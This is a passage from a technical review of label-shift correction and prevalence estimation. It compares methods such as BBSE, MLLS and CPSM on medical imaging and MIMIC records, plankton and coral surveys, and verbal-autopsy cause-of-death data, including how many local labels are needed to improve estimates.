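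These experiments supplied the deployment prevalences instead of estimating them from the images. A later journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that data-driven estimates were accurate and reliable across 30 medical tasks. Neither result carries over to a hospital with a different scanner, because Godau and colleagues explicitly exclude changes in image acquisition and in how a disease appears. They call validation on data from the new site indispensable.

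### When a disease becomes more common in one age group

Prevalence can also rise in only some groups of patients. *A generalized approach to label shift* tests this on MIMIC, the intensive-care records that RLSbench also uses, with 33,166 patients and 308 measurements for each. The classes are four groups of diseases. The researchers resampled the records to give younger and older patients the same prevalence in the source, and to raise it only among patients over 60 in the target.

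The table shows the most extreme version for two of the diseases, with prevalence rising from 20% to 90% among older patients. BBSC is BBSE followed by retraining, and MLLS uses maximum likelihood. SEES and the paper's own model, CPSM, allow prevalence to change differently in each group. "Probability error" is the average gap between a patient's predicted probability and the probability predicted by a model trained on target labels.

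| | COPD: per-class accuracy | COPD: probability error | Kidney disease: per-class accuracy | Kidney disease: probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.582 | 0.254 | 0.738 | 0.200 |
| BBSC | 0.634 | 0.279 | 0.818 | 0.176 |
| MLLS | 0.641 | 0.283 | 0.808 | 0.183 |
| SEES | 0.855 | 0.033 | 0.901 | 0.038 |
| CPSM | 0.845 | 0.067 | 0.899 | 0.032 |

BBSC and MLLS raised per-class accuracy in all 36 settings that combined logistic regression with age groups. For MLLS, this is no evidence of a good prevalence estimate. The experiments count a patient as ill if the adjusted probability exceeds the estimated prevalence. Written in odds, the condition is:

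original odds × (target prior odds / source prior odds) > target prior odds

The target prior cancels out because it appears on both sides of the inequality. Whatever target prior MLLS estimates, the rule flags everyone whose original probability exceeds the source prevalence, so the gain comes from the cut-off.

The probability errors are more informative. BBSC gave a larger error than no correction in five of the 36 settings, and MLLS did in three. Seven of these eight cases involved COPD, a lung disease. A simplified case shows why even a perfect estimate of prevalence may not help. Half of the target patients are young, with a 20% risk of disease, and half are old, with a 90% risk, so overall prevalence is 55%. The measurements reveal nothing else about the disease. The uncorrected classifier gives everyone a probability of 20%, which is right for the young and 70 points too low for the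 old. Reweighting gives everyone 55%, which is 35 points too high for the young and 35 too low for the old. The average error is 35 points with or without the correction.

CPSM had the smallest probability error in 27 of the 36 settings, and SEES had the smallest in the other nine. The test favours CPSM because the researchers gave it the same age groups they used to create the shift. A hospital using CPSM would have to guess which of its recorded variables matters.

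### Monitoring a deployed model

The meaning of a month-to-month jump in a diagnostic model's estimated prevalence depends heavily on how common the disease is. For example, a classifier might have sensitivity and specificity of 0.825, close to the level that the mammography model reached on the IMS Giotto scanner after mapping. A software update then raises its false positive rate from 17.5% to 18.5%, and nothing else changes. If the true prevalence is 30%, the confusion-matrix estimate becomes 31.1%, a change few people would notice, but if the true prevalence is 1.8%, the estimate becomes 3.3%, and cancer appears nearly twice as common as it is.

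Separate estimates for each scanner are more informative than one for the whole hospital. If two machines serve similar patients and the estimate rises on only one, that machine is the more likely cause. If it rises on both, a change in the patients is more plausible, though an update to both machines would look the same. Roschewitz and colleagues (2023) correct each scanner separately and suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that a person can look for other causes.

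The classifier's confidence is a poor check on the estimate, since Sharma and Tapadiva's classifiers made wrong predictions with high confidence on new equipment. Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025), in *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, study methods that use confidence scores to estimate a medical classifier's performance when no diagnoses are available. These methods have the same problem if the scores become unreliable on a new scanner.

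A hospital can avoid these assumptions by confirming diagnoses for a random sample of patients. At a prevalence of 10%, 200 diagnoses give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is better than the 8-point error of the corrected estimate in the original scanner example. Screening would need a larger sample. Only four of 200 women might have cancer, so a useful margin would be 0.4 points, which would take about 4,000 confirmed results. Biopsies also confirm a cancer only some time after the classifier has scored the image.

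## Coral reefs, plankton and causes of death: field data in which both changed

Researchers in marine ecology and public health have measured how many target cases with a confirmed class are needed to outperform prior correction without labels. In both fields, the goal is to estimate the class shares. The target data differ naturally from the source data in both class mix and appearance, although some researchers also resampled them.

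### Plankton and coral surveys

*Quantification in-the-wild* (Beijbom, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) presents two benchmarks made from surveys that produce far more images than anyone can label. In the first, an instrument on a tower off Martha's Vineyard, Massachusetts, draws in seawater and takes about 100,000 pictures of plankton a day. Ecologists want to know each day's mix of species, but they label images from only two randomly chosen hours a month.

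In the second survey, cameras on underwater scooters take about one picture per metre along 2 kilometres of reef per dive. For every 30 consecutive pictures, ecologists estimate the share of the seabed that each type of cover occupies by classifying 50 randomly placed patches in each picture. Labelling the Caribbean pictures by hand would take one person 30 years.

| | Plankton | Coral |
|---|---|---|
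| Labelled source images | 3.3 million, from 2006–2013 | 324,732 patches |
| Targets | 21 separate hours in 2014 | 15 stretches of Caribbean reef |
| Average images per target | 14,248 | 1,480 |
| Classes | 33 | 32 |
| Main change | class mix | class mix and appearance |

The last row is based on how well the classifier identified each of the nine most common classes. This varied little between hours in the plankton data but a lot between stretches of reef, which suggests that the same type of cover looks different from place to place. The plankton data are therefore close to ordinary label shift, and the coral data to relaxed label shift.

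The error measure is the Bray–Curtis distance, which is half the summed absolute error used in RLSbench. A distance of 5% means that the estimate puts 5% of the images in the wrong class, after misclassifications that cancel each other out are excluded.

Beijbom and colleagues compared the raw count with three methods that need no target labels: maximum likelihood, a confusion-matrix correction and a network adapted to each target's unlabelled images. To avoid inverting a confusion matrix with about a thousand entries, they corrected each class separately with the two-class formula and rescaled the results to sum to 1.

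Both corrections were much more accurate than the raw count on plankton but less accurate than it on coral. Maximum likelihood was the best of the four methods on plankton, with an average error of 4.7%. Its loop still converged on coral, so a user who checked only for convergence would not have noticed the problem.

The contrast is good evidence against correcting when appearance changes, because the methods and the number of classes were almost the same in both surveys. But coral is also harder to classify than plankton, and each coral target has about a tenth as many images. Either difference would make a correction noisier even if appearance had stayed the same.

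Correction does not always help with plankton either. *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift* (2024) considers methods that adjust the counts of lake plankton and notes that they improve little on the raw count.

### Labelling a few images from each target

Beijbom and colleagues then labelled between 10 and 150 random images from each target. The simplest way to use these labels is to ignore the classifier and count the classes in the sample. This estimate is unbiased whatever has changed, but it is noisy when the sample is small.

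A second method, the offset estimator, uses the sample to measure the raw count's bias and then subtracts it. Suppose a class makes up 30% of the images and the sample has 100 labels. Counting the labels gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. If the classifier wrongly adds 3% of all images to the class and wrongly leaves out another 3%, the offset estimator's standard error is 2.4 points. If both figures are 10%, the error is 4.5 points, almost the same as counting. These figures fit the results, in which the offset estimator clearly beat counting on plankton but only matched it on coral.

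The third method fine-tunes the network on a mixture of 75% source images and 25% labelled target images. On plankton it compares with the others as follows:

| Method | Labels per target | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0 | 4.7% |
| Counting a random sample | about 150 | about 4.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 25 | 4.1% |
| Fine-tuning | 50 | 3.7% |

The advantage over maximum likelihood is uncertain. Beijbom and colleagues report maximum likelihood's error as 4.7 ± 3.2%. If 3.2 is the standard deviation across the 21 hours, the standard error is about 0.7 points, which is more than the 0.6 points gained with 25 labels. If 3.2 is the standard error, even the result with 50 labels is inconclusive.

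The case for fine-tuning is stronger on coral. Correction without labels had failed there, and fine-tuning also beat counting, especially when labels were few. Beijbom and colleagues recommend fine-tuning because a user may not know which kind of shift to expect. However, a daily plankton estimate would require 25 new labels and a newly tuned network every day, or about 9,000 labels a year.

### Inferring causes of death from interviews

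In many countries most deaths have no medical certificate, so health workers interview the family about the symptoms and an algorithm infers the cause. This is called verbal autopsy. Governments and health agencies mainly want the share of deaths from each cause, which is a class prior.

In *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, King and Lu (2008) proposed using hospital deaths with known causes to estimate the share of deaths from each cause elsewhere, directly from the reported symptoms. Their method makes the label-shift assumption that each cause produces the same reported symptoms in hospital deaths as in deaths elsewhere.

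Reference data from the Population Health Metrics Research Consortium (PHMRC) cover 7,841 adults who died in health facilities at six sites in India, Mexico, the Philippines and Tanzania. Laboratory tests, pathology and medical imaging established the cause of each death, and families answered questions about symptoms. *Bayesian Nested Latent Class Models for Cause-of-Death Assignment using Verbal Autopsies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2021) shows that among people who died of the same cause, the share reported to have had trouble breathing differs widely between sites. The disease may take different forms, or families may describe it differently.

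Clark, Li and McCormick (2018), in *Quantifying the Contributions of Training Data and Algorithm Logic*, trained five versions of the common algorithms on each site and tested them on every site. All five did best on the site they were trained on. This remained true after the researchers resampled the test deaths to vary the mix of causes, so differences in that mix cannot fully explain the result.

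The algorithms did better at the site where they were trained partly because they were tested on the same deaths they were trained on. Clark and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the same-site results. The choice of training site still mattered at least as much as the choice of algorithm on most measures.

### How accurate the cause shares were at a new site

The standard score is called CSMF accuracy, after "cause-specific mortality fraction", the share of deaths from one cause:

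accuracy = 1 − Σ |estimated share − true share| / (2 · (1 − smallest true share))

A perfect estimate scores 1. The worst possible estimate, which assigns every death to the rarest cause, scores 0. Suppose an algorithm mistakes 65% of diarrhoea deaths for pneumonia and half of sepsis deaths for "other", and makes no other errors:

| Cause | True share | Estimated share |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 30% | 49.5% |
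| Diarrhoea | 30% | 10.5% |
| Sepsis | 20% | 10% |
| Other | 20% | 30% |

The differences add up to 0.59, so the accuracy is 1 − 0.59 / 1.6 = 0.63. Giving each cause an equal share would score higher here, at 0.875. Researchers commonly take 0.632 as the score for random guessing, although the true figure depends on how unevenly deaths are spread across the causes.

Li and colleagues trained on five PHMRC sites at a time and estimated the share of deaths from each of 34 causes at the sixth. They compared existing algorithms with their own model, LCVA, which divides each cause into hidden subtypes with different symptoms. One version keeps the mix of subtypes the same across sites, as label shift requires. Another models the new site's mix as a weighted average of the mixes at the training sites. This second version resembles the earlier model in which prevalence changed by age group, except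 that LCVA has to infer the groups.

| Test site | InSilicoVA | FARVA | LCVA, fixed subtypes | LCVA, varying subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico City | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Andhra Pradesh | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Uttar Pradesh | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Dar es Salaam | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Bohol | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pemba | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
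| Average | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

InSilicoVA, one of the most widely used algorithms, scores slightly below the conventional score for guessing on average. Its result for Pemba corresponds to a Bray–Curtis distance of about 57%, compared with 4.7% for maximum likelihood on plankton.

Letting the subtypes vary raised LCVA's average by only 0.01. It helped most in Pemba, the one site where the mix of causes was very different, and made results worse in Dar es Salaam. Without local labels, therefore, modeling the change in class-conditional distributions more realistically gave little benefit.

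The similar mix of causes at the other five sites also makes FARVA look more accurate, because FARVA assumes that the new site has the same mix as the training data. When Li and colleagues resampled each site so that a few causes dominated, FARVA estimated the shares less accurately than InSilicoVA in more than half of the trials at four of the six sites. LCVA with varying subtypes performed better. Field data can therefore contain realistic changes in symptoms and still be an easy test of prior shift.

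### Measuring error rates locally

A small number of local deaths with known causes can provide target error rates for a confusion-matrix estimator, replacing the source error rates, which are its most doubtful part. The formula stays the same. In the first scanner example, using the new scanner's own error rates gives (0.115 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 0.10, the true prevalence, instead of 0.019.

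The labelled deaths only need to have the same error rates as the population, not the same mix of causes, so a hospital sample can be useful even if some diseases are much more common there than in the surrounding villages.

Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift*, used the adult PHMRC deaths, grouped into five broad causes. They trained four algorithms on three countries and estimated the cause shares in the fourth. With no local labels, correcting with source error rates did worse than the raw average for almost every country and algorithm. Adding 25 labeled local deaths did not improve the estimates, but adding 100 improved them greatly in all four countries.

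A rough calculation shows why 25 deaths were too few. The sample had only five deaths from each cause, so the share of cancer deaths that the algorithm correctly classified, for example, had to be estimated from five cases. If the true rate is 60%, the standard error is 22 percentage points with five deaths per cause and 11 points with 20.

To limit the effect of such noisy rates, the method starts from the assumption that the algorithm makes no errors and moves away from the raw average only as local evidence accumulates.

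Datta, Fiksel and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Bayesian transfer learning for population-level etiological distributions*, had earlier tested a similar method on deaths of young children, grouped into the three most common causes and "other". In Tanzania, correction with 50 local deaths gave substantially better estimates than no correction. In India, the corrected and uncorrected estimates were similar even with 400 local deaths. When they resampled the causes so that source and target differed more, the correction helped in both countries, so India's original result may partly reflect a small shift in the priors.

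They also tried training the algorithm on the local deaths. In simulations, using the local deaths alone usually gave poor estimates, and adding them to the source data changed little because the source deaths far outnumbered them. Beijbom and colleagues avoided the second problem by drawing a quarter of their fine-tuning data from the target. They also started from a network already trained on hundreds of thousands of images, whereas an interview algorithm has far fewer examples from which to learn how a few hundred answers relate to each cause.

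More causes require more labels because the number of independent error rates to estimate rises from 20 with five causes to 1,122 with 34. Li and colleagues provided the causes of 30% of deaths at each site as labels and found that correcting with a 34-cause matrix was less effective than putting those labeled deaths directly into LCVA.

They did not compare either method with counting the causes in the random sample of deaths whose causes were revealed. With about 520 deaths in that sample in Dar es Salaam, counting alone would score about 0.9 by a rough calculation. The best method without local labels scored 0.75 there.

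### Borrowing error rates from other countries

Current practice draws on CHAMPS, a child-mortality project in Africa and South Asia that takes tissue samples after death and interviews the family. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (Pramanik, Zeger and colleagues, 2023) used 570 newborn deaths from six countries, an average of fewer than four for each combination of country, true cause and predicted cause. Earlier work had pooled the countries to get enough data, but error rates differed substantially between them, so pooling could bias the correction for any one country.

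Their solution starts from a simple model of the algorithm's mistakes. In this model, the algorithm recognises some deaths from each cause by their distinctive symptoms and distributes the rest among the causes in the same proportions, whatever the true cause. Suppose it recognises 40% of infection deaths, and assigns 20% of unrecognised deaths to infection and 50% to prematurity. It then labels 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52% of infection deaths correctly and mislabels 0.60 × 0.50 = 30% of them as prematurity. For five causes, this model needs nine numbers instead of 20. The full model allows departures from this pattern, and differences between countries, only as far as the data support them.

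*VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides software that includes error rates for seven countries and a combined set for all others, and applies it to a national survey in Mozambique. The software does not correct a cause that the algorithm predicts almost equally often whatever the true cause, because the formula would be unstable.

The correction still assumes that the CHAMPS error rates apply to the deaths in the survey. Pramanik and colleagues (2026) argue that the symptoms of a given cause are fairly universal, but acknowledge that nobody can check the assumption without knowing the true causes. The differences between PHMRC sites are a reason for caution, especially in countries that must use the combined rates.

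### How many labels were enough

For plankton, where correction without labels worked well, fine-tuning needed about 25 labels per target to match it and perhaps 50 to beat it. Counting a random sample needed about 150. For coral, the raw count beat the corrections without any labels. The raw average also beat them for adult verbal autopsy with five broad causes, and improving on that average took somewhere between 25 and 100 labeled local deaths. For children, 50 were enough in Tanzania, but even 400 made little difference in India.

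These differences depend mainly on how accurate the estimate without labels already was. Even if all 34 causes in Dar es Salaam were equally common, the hardest case for counting, a random sample of about 90 deaths would match the best score without local labels. The plankton classifier's estimate was much more accurate, so counting needed more labels to match it, even though a single class dominates the plankton images.

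Labels are also much easier to obtain for images than for causes of death. An ecologist can label any stored picture later, but CHAMPS can sample tissue only when a family consents and staff reach the body in time. The newborn deaths behind its published error rates also occurred in hospitals, and hospital patients may not represent everyone in the population. Verbal autopsy researchers therefore need a correction even when they have enough labels for a simple count.
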